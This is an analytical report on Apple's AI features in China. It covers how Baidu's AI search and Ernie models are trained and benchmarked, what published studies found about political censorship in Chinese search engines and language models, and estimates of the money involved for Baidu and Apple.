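For each question, the system gives the Planner about a dozen tools, since a model can't process the instructions for thousands of them every time. The system also groups tools that do the same job, so the Executor can switch to another if one stops working. Baidu's training method rewards the Planner for a correct final answer, tasks that users accept, the right format and steps that the Executor can carry out.

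### Linking answers to web pages

A language model can write a convincing sentence that none of its sources supports. To make this less common, Baidu trains the Writer to cite web pages that together fully support each claim. Each cited page must also either be necessary to that support or support the claim on its own, which discourages the Writer from adding irrelevant citations.

To create training examples, the researchers collected up to five pages that contained the answer to a question and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a response with citations. A second model checked whether the cited pages supported each claim. If they didn't, the software tried other combinations of pages and then removed any unnecessary ones.

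The researchers then trained the Writer to prefer complete answers over incomplete ones, next to ignore unhelpful pages, and finally to choose correct citations over faulty ones. For the second step, they mixed in two pages that were related to the question but lacked the answer, and two irrelevant pages. Another method trains the Writer against a model that generates misleading pages and reorders the real ones.

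Baidu also uses its users' behaviour for training. One formula subtracts dislikes from likes and divides the result by the sum of page views and clicks. This can teach the Writer what people find helpful, but people may like a wrong answer if it is clear and confident. Citations have a similar weakness, because a cited page can fully support a claim and still be wrong.

### How well Baidu's AI search performed

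Li, Cai and colleagues compared the AI search system with Baidu's older web search. Professional annotators saw results from both without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The AI system's score was its wins minus its losses, divided by all comparisons. It scored 0% on simple questions, 5% on moderately complex ones and 13% on complex ones.

In 100 comparisons, a score of 13% could come from 30 wins, 53 ties and 17 losses, or from 13 wins and 87 ties. The paper gives neither the separate counts nor the number of questions, so it is unclear how often AI search made the results better or worse.

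Baidu then tried the system on 1% of its real search traffic:

- People changed their search query 1.45% less often.
- They viewed 1.04% more pages.
- The number of daily users rose by 1.85%.
- People spent 0.52% longer on the results.

These differences were statistically significant but small. The fall in changed queries is probably the best sign that people found what they wanted. More page views and more time could mean that the results were interesting, or that people had to read more to find an answer.

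*TURA* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Baidu system that also gets live information from other companies' services. Ordinary AI search relies on stored copies of web pages, which can't show whether a particular train still has seats. TURA can query a booking service such as Ctrip to find out. Baidu fully deployed the system in May 2025, and it was serving tens of millions of users.

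The researchers tested TURA on questions from Baidu's search records. The table gives the human ratings. Faithfulness is the share of answers that agree with the pages or services the system used.

| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with web search | 65.3% | 72.4% |
| The same, but searching again while it writes | 67.2% | 77.6% |
| Language model with tools | 76.8% | 81.7% |
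| TURA | 87.5% | 96.2% |

The advantage was smaller in the comparison with the AI search Baidu was already running. On 103 sampled questions, annotators found that TURA satisfied the user in 64.0% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the existing system. The paper reports that TURA was better in "13%", equal in "86%" and worse in "4%", but these figures add up to 103, so they are almost certainly counts of questions. On that reading, TURA led by 9 questions, or 8.7% of the sample, which matches the advantage the paper reports elsewhere.

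TURA also relied on models from Baidu's competitors. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 split up the questions, DeepSeek-V3 made the plans, and another Qwen3 model, which the researchers had trained on DeepSeek's examples, operated the tools. The trained model chose the right tool action 88.3% of the time, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-V3, and typically took 0.75 seconds per step instead of 8.7. TURA used Ernie to find suitable tools for each question. An AI search from Baidu on the iPhone would therefore not necessarily have relied much on Ernie.

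Baidu may since have replaced some of these models with its own. China Science Daily's *百度发布两款应用模型* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026, eight days after the first iOS 27.3 beta, Baidu presented a version of Ernie it had first developed for Baidu Search. The model saves memory by compressing its record of earlier text as it writes, which lowers the cost of each answer. A slower model evaluates its output and helps improve it.

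According to the same article, Baidu Search accepts speech, pictures and text, and can use tools for complicated tasks. Baidu Search therefore fits the July description of an AI search for images and text much better than the iPhone feature does.

### Ernie's understanding of images

Ernie can also answer questions about pictures. To find similar pictures, an image search can reduce a lamp to a single embedding, but to answer questions, a language model needs information about where things are and what any text says. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's Ernie team, describes how the model uses one network to capture fine details and another to capture the meaning of the scene. Ernie combines their results for each group of four neighbouring patches of the picture into one set of numbers, then processes these sets together with the words of the question.

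Baidu compared Ernie 5.0 with leading models from other companies. The table contains five of the 19 tests on still images. Higher scores are better, and the maximum OCRBench score is 1,000.

| Test | Task | Ernie 5.0 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | Factual questions about pictures | 67.64 | 62.37 | 55.84 | 74.06 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in pictures | 878 | 863 | 804 | 909 |
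| DocVQA | Questions about scanned documents | 95.45 | 95.44 | 94.16 | 90.70 |
| HallusionBench | Resisting illusions and invented details | 63.87 | 64.01 | 66.58 | 73.48 |
| VLMs Are Blind | Simple questions about shapes and lines | 91.38 | 75.13 | 69.60 | 80.83 |

Ernie beat Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on 13 of the 19 tests, GPT-5 on 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 10, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro on only two. In early 2026, Cheng relayed a stronger claim from Baidu that Ernie's language and multimodal abilities surpassed those of both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Baidu ran the tests with its own evaluation software, and some of the differences are tiny.

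SimpleVQA is probably the closest test to what iPhone users do with the Ask button. Ernie's lead over Qwen3-VL on it suggests that Baidu could have competed for that job in 2026. But Apple had reportedly turned to Alibaba by February 2025, almost a year before Ernie 5.0 came out, so these results do little to explain Apple's choice.

Baidu has also released a newer model, Ernie 5.5. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported that developers could use the first fully trained version through an API from 11 November. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported that they could download it two weeks later. Ernie 5.0's scores are therefore an outdated measure of what Baidu can do with images.

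### An independent comparison with Google

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, compared the AI answers that the two search engines show alongside ordinary results. The researchers, from the Politecnico di Milano, took 500 questions that people had asked Microsoft's Bing, translated them into Chinese, and submitted both versions to Baidu and Google between 20 June and 10 July 2026.

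Baidu gave an AI answer to 82.0% of the Chinese questions and Google to 97.6%. For the English versions, the figures were 4.0% for Baidu and 97.0% for Google. Baidu gave AI answers most often to Chinese questions about health (97.7%) and least often to those about shopping (70.6%), though the sample contained few of either.

The two companies relied on very different websites. The table covers the answers to the Chinese questions.

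| Measure | Baidu | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of websites shown with an answer | 15.0 | 18.6 |
| Different websites across all answers | 443 | 2,843 |
| Share of references to the most common website | 27.1% | 6.6% |
| Concentration (0 means all websites appear equally often) | 0.895 | 0.500 |

Baidu's most common sources included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer site. The study counted these as separate websites, so the 27.1% figure understates Baidu's reliance on its own services. The training described above rewards the Writer for citing pages that support its claims, but not for choosing independent ones. Google and Baidu had 103 websites in common, about 3% of all that appeared.

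The answers themselves were more alike. The researchers compared the answers' embeddings, much as an image search compares pictures. The median similarity score was 0.813 between Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers, slightly higher than the 0.791 between Google's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. But two answers can have very similar embeddings and still give different dates or doses, and the software processed only the beginning of long answers. The researchers did not check whether either company's answers were correct.

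The researchers also worked from Milan, where Baidu may behave differently than it does in China. The translated foreign questions they used may not represent what Chinese users ask. The study used no photos, so it provides no independent evidence on the quality of Baidu's image search on the iPhone.

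## Studies of political filtering in Baidu search and Chinese language models

Companies that run search engines or chatbots in China must keep banned political content out of them, so an iPhone user there who presses Search or Ask may get an incomplete result without noticing. Researchers have measured this filtering in Baidu's web search, in Baidu's and Alibaba's chat services, and in the models behind them, but not in Apple's release. The newest study dates from September 2026, before developers received the iOS 27.3 beta, and there is no known filtering test of the beta. Any conclusion about the iPhone is therefore an inference from how the same companies' other products behaved.

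### Censorship rules in web search

The most detailed measurement of censorship in Baidu's search is more than three years old. For *Missing Links* (2023), the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab looked for censorship rules on eight platforms that people in China can use, including Baidu's search engine and Microsoft's Bing, the only one of the eight run by a foreign company. A rule is a word or combination of words that makes a platform withhold results when it appears in a query.

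A search may return an empty page because of a censorship rule or because no pages match. To distinguish the two on platforms that gave no notice of censorship, the researchers combined the test text with a query that was certain to have results. If the page was still empty, a rule had to be responsible. Their software then removed parts of the text until only the words that triggered the rule were left.

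The researchers distinguished hard censorship, which removes all results, from soft censorship, which allows results only from approved sources. On Baidu, the approved sources were mostly licensed news sites and government or Communist Party websites. Someone who searches for a softly censored name gets an ordinary-looking page of links, with no obvious sign that anything is missing.

Citizen Lab ran three experiments:

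- In October 2022, the researchers tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia. Baidu censored 219 of them, all but two softly, and Bing censored 189.
- In February 2023, they tested 505,903 words and phrases from blocklists that other Chinese products had used. They found 60,774 different rules across the platforms.
- From January 2023, they tested text from news articles as it came out. By 2 April they had found another 1,493 rules on Baidu. One removed all results for searches that combined Xi Jinping, Putin and "arrest warrant", about two weeks after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin.

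The number of rules is a poor guide to how much a platform censors. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing 习, the character for Xi Jinping's surname, while Bing had one. But Bing's rule covered every query with that character, including searches for an actress named Xi Xue. The researchers therefore estimated how many web pages each rule affected. By that measure, Bing censored politics and religion more broadly than Baidu, while Baidu censored pornography, illegal goods and other crime more broadly. The estimate is rough because it counts pages that mention the words, not the searches people make.

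Later work suggests the basic system stayed in place for at least some time. Knockel and Dirks (2023), in *Chinese censorship following the death of Li Keqiang*, again found both hard and soft censorship of search queries after the former premier died. In June 2024, Rest of World reported that Citizen Lab had found heavier censorship in Bing's translation service than in Baidu's.

These measurements concern text, and a photo of a lamp contains no words for a rule to match. Baidu could instead filter image searches by leaving banned pictures out of its collection, showing pictures only from approved websites, or recognising a banned photo from the embedding it computes to find similar ones. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from as early as 2018 of image filtering on the Chinese messaging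 app WeChat.

A missing picture would also be harder to notice than a missing web page, because similar pictures can still fill the screen even if Baidu has removed the best match.

### Three causes of a missing answer

A language model generates its own answer, so information can go missing in more ways. Suppose a user photographs an old picture of a protest, presses Ask and gets no useful reply from Qwen. Qwen's training data may have included too little about the protest, because censors had removed most accounts of it before Alibaba collected the data. Qwen may have the information, but Alibaba trained it to avoid the subject, which is called a learned refusal. Or Qwen may be able to answer, but separate software on Alibaba's servers, called a service filter, blocks the question or the reply.

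Alibaba could update a service filter overnight without changing the model. Learned refusals and gaps in the training data are harder to fix, although a web search can fill some of the gaps.

Choosing an American model would not completely avoid the training data problem. Fortune (2026) described a *Nature* study of Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models. The evidence suggests that China's information controls can affect models built outside China, though it does not show that the Chinese government deliberately manipulated them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports signs of censorship in every model examined.

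### The same questions for Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. They asked most of the models each question 100 times.

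BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Completely wrong answers made up about 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses and 6% to 10% of those from OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

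An error like that could come from a gap in the training data or from deliberate filtering. Pan and Xu tested the training data explanation by comparing refusals in Chinese and English. If the data were the main cause, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese, since Chinese text is more heavily censored. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole difference between Chinese and American models either.

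The researchers could not distinguish refusals the models had learned from those produced by service filters, and they caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also of limited use for the iPhone because they tested a 2023 version of Ernie Bot, only in Chinese, and did not test Qwen.

Other studies give very different figures for Qwen. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 Max refused 70.8% of English requests about China and 12.5% of those about foreign subjects. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the rates alone do not show whether the model or a service filter was responsible. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 10,030 sensitive prompts. The model clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

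Alibaba may have made its newer models stricter, or the prompts may have been too different to compare. The low figure also counts only clear refusals, so it excludes answers that repeat official positions. Models from the same company can differ considerably even within one test. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models comply with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied 78 percentage points less often with requests involving claims critical of China than with those involving harmless claims, while the difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 55 points. Since Apple reportedly uses several Qwen models, neither of the two Qwen figures is a reliable estimate for Siri or Visual Intelligence.

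*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. But the researchers also counted as refusals some replies in which a model only said it did not know the person, so not every refusal they counted was censorship.

Wrong or one-sided answers may be a bigger problem for users than refusals because they are harder to notice. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* covers an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models, including Ernie and Qwen, with ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time.

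Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English on a ten-question test about Taiwan's sovereignty, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Ten questions is a small sample, and on a disputed subject the score depends heavily on which answers the researchers accept.

### Photos of sensitive subjects

The published test most like using the Ask button is in *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Researchers showed about 200 pictures to models including Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, and asked them to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning. Most of the pictures concerned 12 sensitive topics, such as Tiananmen, Tibet, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

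Researchers ran Qwen on two companies' servers. On Alibaba's international service, it answered fewer than 30% of the requests with sensitive pictures. The usual error message was that the input or output "may contain inappropriate content". On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98% of requests in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese.

This comparison separates the causes better than any of the question-and-answer tests. The model was the same, so Alibaba's service filter probably caused most of the missing answers. The refusals on the American servers almost always came from the model itself. Since Qwen described nearly all the pictures when asked in English, those refusals are unlikely to be due to a lack of knowledge.

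The filter also blocked some requests about harmless pictures. Alibaba's service answered 85% of requests about a set of control pictures that mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. Qwen answered all of these requests on the American servers. An iPhone user could have the same problem with a holiday photo that includes a demonstration.

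Ernie answered almost every request, but the researchers reached it through servers in the United States, so this is weak evidence about filters on Baidu's own service. Ernie still tended, like the other Chinese models, to leave out words such as "crackdown" when describing pictures of Tiananmen. Shown a photo of a Falun Gong protest in London, it mentioned China's persecution of the group in English, but in Simplified Chinese it told the user to resist "the infiltration of cults".

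American models can also give vague answers. ChatGPT described a picture of former Chinese president Hu Jintao only as a man in formal clothes, probably because OpenAI restricts the identification of people. A model's failure to name someone in a picture is therefore weak evidence of political censorship.

The researchers could not test Alibaba's services inside China because access required a Chinese phone number or a business account. Alibaba's filters in China are unlikely to be looser than those on its international service, and Qwen requests from Chinese iPhones go to servers in China. Pressing Ask on a picture of Tiananmen in 1989 would therefore most likely produce an error or a refusal, whichever Qwen model Apple uses. The security mechanism on the phone could add another check that none of these studies measured.

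### Filters in Baidu's and Alibaba's chat services

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested the filters on five Chinese chat services. They asked each service 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each question five times. They recorded both the data each service sent and the text on the screen, so they could tell when software separate from the language model had stopped an answer. In one case, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader, but the service then replaced the answer with a content warning.

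The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service | Company | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of 1,200 attempts, usually after the model had started or finished writing. Qwen more often blocked the question before the model could answer. Blocks on questions were very consistent, but blocks on answers varied because the models worded their replies differently each time, so the same question could get an answer one day and a warning the next.

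Baidu's service blocked three times as many questions as Alibaba's did. If Apple had used Baidu-Chat for written answers, iPhone users might have seen more interruptions. But Alibaba's lower count does not show that Qwen gave people more information than Baidu did. Ablove and colleagues did not measure learned refusals, and a service has less to block if its model already avoids the subject. Doubao, for example, had by far the fewest blocks, yet a later version explicitly refused 98.6% of the requests about China in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

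*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how DeepSeek's R1 model answered questions about 646 sensitive topics through the company's interface for developers. When the service blocked an answer, it returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which distinguished blocked answers from those in which the model had left something out. iPhone users see only what Apple's software displays, and may have no way to tell the two apart.

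### Asking in Chinese or English

The studies had different findings on how much the language of a question affects the response. Qwen's service blocked 24 questions in Simplified Chinese and 16 in English, and the gap was similar in the picture test on American servers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, in which the answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin.

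English was sometimes the more restricted language. Ernie refused to describe a set of pictures of purged Chinese officials when asked in English, but described them in Simplified Chinese, in terms close to the government's own. The choice of language seems to affect what a model has learned to say more than what a service filter blocks. It may therefore make little difference for iPhone users, whose questions pass through Alibaba's servers.

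### Apple's responsibility

Apple can argue that it has no lawful alternative. It cannot offer unfiltered answers in China, where the government also blocks ChatGPT and Google's services. People there already face the same limits when they use Baidu or the Qwen app. If Apple had left Qwen out, its customers would have lost a convenient tool without gaining access to any banned information.

This argument is fairly strong for the Search button, since every legal provider of image search has to follow the content rules. It is weaker for Siri and the camera's Ask button, because Apple is bringing a filtered chatbot to people who may never have chosen one. Pan and Xu argue that filtering does the most harm to people who know little about a subject and want the facts. They also warn that people may not notice filtering when a model is built into another product, such as a search engine or an assistant.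 Someone planning a trip with Siri would not expect political filtering, but DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

The filtering in Apple's version also continues outside China, because the phone's built-in buttons still lead to Qwen and Baidu there, although the owner can install other apps. Apple would need a different justification for this, such as the terms of its Chinese approval, because it lacks a legal alternative only inside China.

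Citizen Lab found that Bing's political censorship rules were broader than Baidu's, although both companies operated under the same laws. This challenges the argument that an American company might resist censorship demands better than a Chinese one. Citizen Lab was writing about search companies such as Google, but the point also applies to Apple. The finding doesn't show that Apple has asked for stricter filters. It suggests that the law leaves companies some choice over how much they block, and Apple could use its importance as a customer to ask Alibaba and Baidu for narrower rules.

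Apple also controls what appears on the screen. In March 2025, Qwen's own website displayed a warning when it removed an answer. If Siri shows that warning, users will know that Alibaba withheld something, but if it shows a general error message instead, they may think the connection failed.

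## Financial and market data

Neither Apple nor Baidu has published the terms of their 2026 arrangement, so it is unclear whether either company pays the other. On plausible assumptions, the image search would bring Baidu only a tiny part of its revenue. Apple has more at stake because its sales in Greater China exceed $17 billion a quarter, but those sales were already growing fast before it could offer the AI features there.

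### Who pays whom

The only reported payment was part of the failed 2024 plan, under which Apple was paying for Baidu's models and the computing, according to MacRumors. Apple was in effect buying a component, like a screen or memory chip. A language model uses computing time for every answer, and answers inside Siri have no advertisements beside them to cover the cost.

Search companies usually pay device makers to be the default search engine. Court records from the US government's antitrust case against Google show that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default in Apple's Safari browser. An economist testifying for Google put Apple's share of the advertising revenue from those searches at 36%. The arrangement is profitable for Google because many people who search for a product see advertisements, and few of them change the default.

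Baidu's default place in the camera feature looks more like Google's position than like the 2024 plan. Image search costs less to run than a chatbot and sends people to Baidu's results, where Baidu could sell advertising or links to shops. This suggests that Baidu would pay Apple, perhaps through a share of that revenue.

Baidu may pay Apple little or nothing. Testers saw only similar pictures, so there may be no advertising revenue to share yet. Apple also needed an image search that works in China, so Baidu could ask for a fee or at least refuse to pay one. The companies could have agreed to exchange no money, as Apple and OpenAI reportedly did. Or they could have added image search to whatever contract already makes Baidu the default for web search on Chinese iPhones, in which case it may not have a separate price.

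Baidu's accounts are unlikely to show whether it earns money from Apple Intelligence search. Baidu could include a fee from Apple in its cloud or AI application revenue without listing it separately, and it would count advertising next to the pictures as online marketing.

### Baidu's advertising and AI revenue

Baidu reported its results for July to September 2026 on 16 November. Its revenue was 30.81 billion yuan, 1% less than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026). About 25 billion yuan came from what Baidu calls its general business, which appears to be everything except its video streaming company, iQiyi.

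The table breaks down the general business, using figures from 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

| Revenue, July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketing (advertising) | 11.9 | −22% |
| New AI businesses, total | 13.2 | +37% |
| of which AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | +94% |
| of which AI applications | 2.6 | About the same |
| of which AI-native marketing | 2.4 | −15% |

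The two main lines probably overlap, because AI-native marketing, which includes advertising through chatbots and computer-generated presenters, seems to count as both online marketing and AI.

Baidu's advertising revenue was already falling in the same quarter of 2025, when it dropped 18% from a year earlier to 15.3 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. That implies about 18.7 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2024, so Baidu has lost over a third of its quarterly advertising revenue in two years.

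Baidu's main app is also losing users, with 604 million a month in September 2026, down from 708 million a year earlier. A default place on the iPhone could help Baidu reach people who no longer open its app. The number of iPhone owners in this group is unknown, and some of those who press Search will already be Baidu users.

Baidu's growth in AI revenue has little to do with search. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure, which Baidu rents to other companies, grew by about 4 billion yuan in a year. That is more than the growth of the AI businesses as a whole, because AI-native marketing revenue fell. Revenue from renting out graphics chips, the processors that run most AI models, nearly tripled. Searches by iPhone users add nothing to cloud infrastructure revenue unless Apple also pays Baidu for computing.

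中国商报 reports that Baidu attributed the fall in AI-native marketing to changes in competition and to its decision to put user experience ahead of short-term revenue while it rebuilt its search around AI. If Baidu treats the iPhone the same way, it may show few advertisements there at first, even if Apple allows them.

Baidu has enough money to wait for a return. It held 276.6 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in cash and investments at the end of September, and expects to announce its first dividend before the end of the year. But its third-quarter net profit was only 1.4 billion yuan, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), so a large payment to Apple for the default position would noticeably affect its profit.

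### Share prices on 15 July 2026

The CAC's announcement appeared around the time the Hong Kong stock exchange closes, so investors in New York were the first to trade on the news. Alibaba's American shares rose 4.79% that day, after being up more than 7% at one point. Baidu's rose just over 1%, according to 东方财富网's *全球市场* (2026).

That could suggest that investors valued Alibaba's role much more highly than Baidu's, although Chinese shares in general rose that day. The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which follows Chinese companies listed in the United States, gained 2.92%. Alibaba beat the index by almost two percentage points, while Baidu, which confirmed that day that it was working with Apple, trailed it.

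The table shows how the shares moved on four trading days in New York.

| Trading day | Baidu | Alibaba | China index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Over +4% | Over +11% | +2.05% |
| 14 July | −3.23% | −0.03% | −0.11% |
| 15 July | Over +1% | +4.79% | +2.92% |
| 16 July | +1.20% | −0.17% | +1.79% |

Baidu's shares rose 1% on 15 July, less than the 3% they had lost the day before, a fall that 东方财富网's *热门中概股涨跌不一，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收跌0.11%* (2026) reported without giving a cause. Because the shares can move that much on an ordinary day, nobody can tell what caused the 1% gain. On 16 July, when American investors had had time to read about Baidu's search feature, the shares again rose less than the index, as 第一财经's *热门中概股多数上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨1.79%* (2026) shows.

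Alibaba's gain on 15 July was also much smaller than its jump a week earlier, on the day of the CAC's registration, which had not yet been announced. Some investors may have heard early, but there is no evidence of this. 东方财富网's *纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨2.05% 阿里巴巴涨超11%* (2026) also lists gains of more than 4% for the online shop JD.com and more than 5% for iQiyi, neither of which has a reported part in Apple's plans.

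Hong Kong investors had their first full day to react on 16 July. By mid-morning, Baidu and Alibaba were each up more than 4%, and a headline in the financial news outlet 财闻 said Apple had led to a revaluation of both companies. But Hong Kong's index of technology shares was also up 3%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had gained 5%. Xiaomi competes with Apple and had just registered its own AI service, so a deal with Apple can't explain its rise. Part of the gain in Hong Kong was probably a delayed response to the previous night's trading in New York.

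Even if no other news had affected share prices, their reaction would be hard to convert into a value for the deal. Alibaba was worth $282.1 billion at the close on 15 July, about $13 billion more than the day before, or roughly $5 billion more after subtracting the rise in the index. That would be a very high value for answering questions on iPhones, and other news about Alibaba could account for some or all of it. Share prices also respond only to what investors did not already expect, and investors had known since February 2025 that Apple was working with both companies. A small rise for Baidu is therefore consistent with either a worthless deal or a valuable one that investors already expected.

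### An estimate of image search revenue

Without published terms, the best available approach is to multiply some assumptions together. The three below are illustrative and do not come from Apple or Baidu:

- 50 million iPhones in China use Apple Intelligence.
- Each makes 0.2 image searches a day through Baidu, or one every five days.
- Baidu earns 10 yuan per thousand searches, or one hundredth of a yuan each.

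The phones would make 10 million searches a day, or 3.65 billion a year. At 10 yuan per thousand searches, Baidu would earn 36.5 million yuan a year, or about $5.4 million.

The 36.5 million yuan is a very small sum for Baidu. In the latest quarter, the company took in that much total revenue roughly every two and a half hours, and that much advertising revenue in just under seven hours. At the latest quarterly level, online marketing revenue would total 47.6 billion yuan over four quarters, and the iPhone searches would make up less than 0.1% of it.

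Changing the assumptions makes a large difference to the result, but seldom enough to matter to Baidu:

| Assumption | Revenue a year | Share of online marketing |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 36.5 million yuan | 0.08% |
| 20 million phones | 14.6 million yuan | 0.03% |
| 100 million phones | 73 million yuan | 0.15% |
| One search every 50 days | 3.65 million yuan | 0.01% |
| One search a day | 182.5 million yuan | 0.38% |
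| 1 yuan per thousand searches | 3.65 million yuan | 0.01% |
| 100 yuan per thousand searches | 365 million yuan | 0.77% |
| The highest value of all three | 3.65 billion yuan | 7.7% |

The market research firm Canalys estimated that Apple shipped 42.9 million iPhones in mainland China in 2024. At that rate, it would ship 50 million in about 14 months. The oldest compatible model came out in 2023, so more than 50 million phones there could probably run Apple Intelligence. But some owners will never turn it on, and many who do will never hold down the camera button to look something up.

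How often people will search is harder to guess. People who shop with their camera might search several times a day, while most people may try the feature once and forget it. Shopping apps under the same button would take some of the most valuable searches away from Baidu.

Revenue per search is the least certain of the three. Advertisers will pay something for a search using a photo of a shoe, but almost nothing for one using a photo of a wild flower. If Baidu shows no advertisements with the results, it earns no direct revenue however many people search.

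Baidu's revenue per existing user gives a rough upper limit on what it could earn per iPhone. Dividing its online marketing revenue by the 604 million users of its app gives about 79 yuan per user per year. This somewhat overstates what an app user brings in, because Baidu also sells advertising outside the app. In the first version of the estimate, each iPhone brings in only 0.73 yuan. If each of the 50 million iPhones brought in 79 yuan, Baidu would gain 3.9 billion yuan a year, about 8% of its online marketing revenue. This is very unlikely, because the iPhone's camera search would have to earn Baidu about as much per user as its whole app does.

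These are revenues before costs. If Baidu gave Apple the 36% share that Google reportedly pays, Apple would receive about 13 million yuan ($2 million) in the first version. Google's payment in 2022 was about ten thousand times as large. Baidu's payment would be negligible for Apple, so convenience and the quality of the results probably mattered more than the payment in choosing a supplier.

Baidu may also want to be the default because users' clicks are valuable for training. Being the default keeps a competitor out, and Baidu may see image search as a first step towards a larger role, for example in Siri AI. The estimate excludes these benefits, and there is no good way to quantify them.

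### Apple's sales in Greater China

Apple had record revenue of $479 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September (Apple, 2026). In the last quarter of that year, sales in Greater China rose by 21% to $17.54 billion, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). The region accounted for 15% of Apple's revenue for the quarter, and the company's total revenue rose by 12%.

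Apple's sales in Greater China fell short of analysts' forecasts in an otherwise strong quarter, according to 凤凰网's *苹果新CEO上任后首份财报* (2026). The report does not link the shortfall to AI.

A small change in these sales would be worth far more to Apple than any likely payment for image search. If the AI features raised revenue in Greater China by 1%, Apple would gain about $175 million a quarter, over 30 times what Baidu would earn from the searches in a year in the first version of the estimate. Only a little of that gain would be due to Baidu, since image search is one of more than a dozen features. Still, the possible gain helps explain why Apple would want a working Search button even if it had to pay for it.

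### Whether missing AI features cost Apple sales

Commentators have often blamed Apple's troubles in China on its lack of AI features there. The argument looked strong in early 2025. Canalys estimated that Apple's shipments in mainland China had fallen by 17% in 2024 and that Apple had lost first place, falling behind the Chinese companies Vivo and Huawei. Chinese phone makers were advertising their own AI assistants, while iPhone buyers in China got none of the AI features that Apple was promoting abroad.

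Apple's revenue in Greater China rose by 38% to $25.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, while Apple Intelligence was still unavailable on mainland iPhones and had no approval or release date. This strong recovery makes it less likely that the feature's absence was the main cause of the 2024 fall in sales. New models and competitors' prices probably mattered more to most buyers.

The quarter that ended in September 2026 is a less clear test. The CAC made its announcement near the start of the quarter, so customers could have bought iPhones that summer expecting the AI features to arrive soon. Apple also began selling new iPhones in September. Its Greater China figures include Hong Kong and Taiwan, where customers could already use Apple Intelligence, so they do not show mainland China separately.

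Apple's strong growth shows that it can sell iPhones in China without AI, but doesn't prove that the missing features cost it nothing. With them, Apple might have grown by 25% instead of 21%. The difference would be about $580 million in one quarter, and the published results would not show it.

Apple does not seem to have lost customers in large numbers. Its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, reported in November that the number of Apple devices in use had reached a record in every region, including Greater China. That number can rise even when new phones sell badly, because people keep old ones longer. The record suggests that few owners switched to a Chinese phone for its AI, though some may have put off buying a new iPhone.

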